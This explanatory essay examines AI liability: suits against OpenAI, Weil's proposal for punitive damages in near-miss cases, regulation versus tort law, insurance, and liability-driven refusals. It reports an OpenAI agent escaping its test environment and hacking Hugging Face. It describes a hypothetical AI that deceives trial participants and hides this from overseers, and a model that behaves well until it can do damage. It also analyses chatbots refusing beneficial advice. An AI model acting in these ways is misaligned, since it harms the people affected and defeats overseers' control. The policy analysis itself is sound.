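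Several current suits concern people harmed by a chatbot's user. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In one of the cases, it also said it couldn't have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

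In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). OpenAI had pointed to a parallel case in state court, but Seeborg reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). A suit filed in November alleges that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan her husband's murder (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

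American courts generally excuse a company if it could not have foreseen that somebody would misuse its product. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. But the researchers expect states to differ, as states do over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings. Until appeals courts rule, a claimant can't be sure she has a case.

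### A lawsuit that no victim had to pay for

In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a test in which a model writes a computer worm at the developer's request, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer might be liable for careless testing. In a similar but less destructive incident in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

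On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

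The state pays for this case, so it doesn't depend on whether any victim can afford a lawyer. Bonta can also ask for changes before a larger accident happens. A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it harmed her in a different way from everyone else.

Making a company give up its profits can also deter it when victims don't sue. In the example of the 1,000 victims, the developer saved $3 million by leaving out a safety measure. If a court took away that $3 million, the developer would gain nothing by leaving the measure out, even if no victim sued. But if the state brought only half of such cases, the developer would still gain $1.5 million on average. Attorneys general have limited staff and many other priorities, so they can't replace private claims entirely.

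States can share the work of suing. On October 14, eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states used the same outside lawyers and that large parts of the complaints were identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, especially for children. Iowa added a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents.

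Congress may also widen liability. In October several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly to encourage companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

### Catastrophe and near misses

Cheap lawsuits do least to deter the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one, because it can't pay more than it has. Economists call such a company judgment-proof for the part of the damages it can't pay. After a severe enough disaster, there may also be no working courts to order payment.

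*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where an AI system caused limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

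*0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion*

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of her $100,000. The punitive award is 200 times the harm, and American courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples. They also usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks claimants could rarely prove in AI cases. He proposes that courts or legislatures change both rules, preferably by statute so that developers know in advance.

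The plan works only if near misses happen and lead to lawsuits. If a developer expects a risky deployment to lead to such a lawsuit one time in ten, the $2 billion award adds $200 million to its expected costs. Courts could raise the award to compensate, but then fewer developers could pay it.

Cheaper lawsuits could expose some near misses. The person who lost her place in the fitness class would have a reason to sue if a jury could consider what else an agent that hacks a booking system might do. But with $20 million at stake, her case would interest a lawyer even if the complaint were expensive to prepare. She would also need experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and AI has done little to reduce their fees. Large punitive awards would also attract weak claims, since a 0.1 percent chance of $20 million is worth $20,000.

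### Preventing the warning instead of the disaster

Weil concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small incidents may do little about catastrophic risk. Suppose a deployment has a 5 percent chance of leading to a case like the clinical trial, which would cost the developer $2.01 billion. The developer's expected liability is about $100 million. It can buy either of two measures, or both.

| | Narrow filter | Deeper fix |
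|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 million | $50 million |
| Reduction in small incidents | 90% | 50% |
| Reduction in catastrophic risk | None | 50% |
| Saving in liability if bought alone | $90 million | $50.25 million |
| Extra saving if bought after the other | $45 million | $5 million |

The developer buys only the filter, because adding the deeper fix would save it just $5 million more. But the deeper fix would have cut the expected cost of a catastrophe from $2 billion to $1 billion. The filter also prevents most of the incidents that might have warned people about the danger.

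One remedy is to award large punitive damages only where the best way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This avoids rewarding a developer for a narrow filter as if it had reduced both risks, but a jury would need to know how each precaution affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Weil sees no strong reason to expect that small incidents will be rare or that preventing them will be largely separate from preventing catastrophe, but he acknowledges that other policies might be needed if he is wrong.

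The Hugging Face break-in gives his view some support, since it revealed a problem before anything much worse happened. It is weaker evidence that small incidents will reliably come before large ones, because a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage would leave no near miss to sue over.

### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give liability a smaller role. They think regulation should come first, with tort law filling the gap until regulation is in place and strengthening it afterwards. A regulator can require precautions against a disaster too large for any company to pay for. It can also require developers to investigate and document risks, which a company worried about lawsuits may prefer not to do.

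They also worry about which companies will take the most risk. Suppose ten developers estimate the danger of releasing a similar model, each with some error. The developer that most underestimates the danger will expect the smallest damages and be the most eager to release. More frequent claims do not correct that error if the developer still thinks an accident won't happen, whereas a mandatory safety test applies whatever the developer believes.

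Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and must do it before an accident has provided any evidence. He thinks regulation is good at spreading established safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. Since nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, he wants developers to have a financial reason to find out. He would also require them to carry insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that an overconfident company needs a more cautious insurer to agree to the risk.

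Which side is right depends partly on the kind of harm. When injuries are frequent and traceable, courts can learn from actual cases, and developers can reduce their liability by taking precautions that regulators haven't thought of. For a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case unless near misses are common. Cheaper lawsuits therefore do much more to deter frequent, traceable injuries than to deter such disasters.

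### What insurers would do with many small claims

Insurance could weaken the effect of these claims. If an insurer pays the claims and charges the developer the same premium however careful it is, the developer has less reason to take care, which economists call moral hazard. But an insurer can also make a developer safer by charging it less for better precautions, inspecting its systems or refusing to cover it.

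*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews evidence that some insurers have funded safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged them to hide information. Trout expects insurers to improve safety more for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders than for small product accidents, where customers already put pressure on companies. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

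Insurers can price frequent small claims more easily than rare disasters. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100,000 because of an AI agent. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually be within about $2 million of that. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single fault would affect them all at once, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected total is still $10 million, but a $1 billion payout would bankrupt a small insurer.

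This worry is realistic because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions, and many small claims could speed this up by showing them a risk they had been covering for free.

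An exclusion makes a large developer pay for its own accidents, which preserves its reason to be careful. But a small company that uses someone else's model may be unable to pay, and its victims then get nothing unless they can hold the model's developer liable.

The wording of an insurance policy can determine who pays claims that are cheap to bring. If the developer of the faulty agent has to pay the first $50,000 of every claim, it pays all 1,000 of the $8,000 claims itself. If the policy instead treats them as a single event, the developer pays the first $50,000 and the insurer pays the rest. The developer then has little direct reason to buy the $3 million safety measure, unless the insurer requires it or raises the premium.

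Trout and colleagues want insurers to set safety standards, test AI agents regularly and charge according to the results. They argue that insurers can't rely on past claims alone, because the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a model may be out of date before the claims against it are settled. Many small claims could still give both insurers and developers an early warning.

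They think that private insurers could, with strain, cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, but that larger losses would need government support. Trout recommends requiring the leading developers to insure catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, since no independent party would then be there to demand precautions.

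### When a chatbot refuses to help

A developer can also avoid claims by making its chatbot less useful. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor also sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

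If these allegations are true, more caution would have been good. But a developer that wants to avoid such suits may also refuse to answer questions on which its advice does more good than harm. Suppose a health answer is worth $5 to the average user, and one answer in 100,000 causes a $200,000 injury. The expected harm is $2 per answer, so answering is worthwhile for society, but the developer earns only 10 cents per answer.

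If 2 percent of the injured recover their losses, liability costs the developer 4 cents per answer, and it keeps answering. If cheaper lawsuits raise the share to 20 percent, liability costs 40 cents per answer, and the developer refuses to answer. People who go without good advice as a result will rarely have anyone to sue, so the developer doesn't pay for that harm.

Negligence law reduces this problem, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for injuries that still occur. Strict liability makes it worse, unless the developer can charge users more for the answers. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise AI that benefits the public. That could work for medical research, but it is hard to see how a government would subsidise each useful answer from a chatbot.

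The same problem could affect legal advice and so reduce the supply of cheap lawsuits. The insurer Nippon wants OpenAI to pay for the filings that ChatGPT helped a former claimant write. Suppose a chatbot charges 100 users $20 each and drafts a complaint for each of them, and 40 of the complaints are weak and cost the defendant $10,000 each. If the chatbot's developer had to cover those costs, it would earn $2,000 and owe $400,000. It would do better to refuse all 100 people, including the 60 with sound claims, some of whom may want to sue an AI developer.

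A narrower rule would do less damage. Courts could hold developers liable for specific failures they can reasonably prevent, such as an AI system inventing a court decision, but not when a claimant just has a losing case. Developers would then have a reason to check citations without having to guarantee that every user has a good case.
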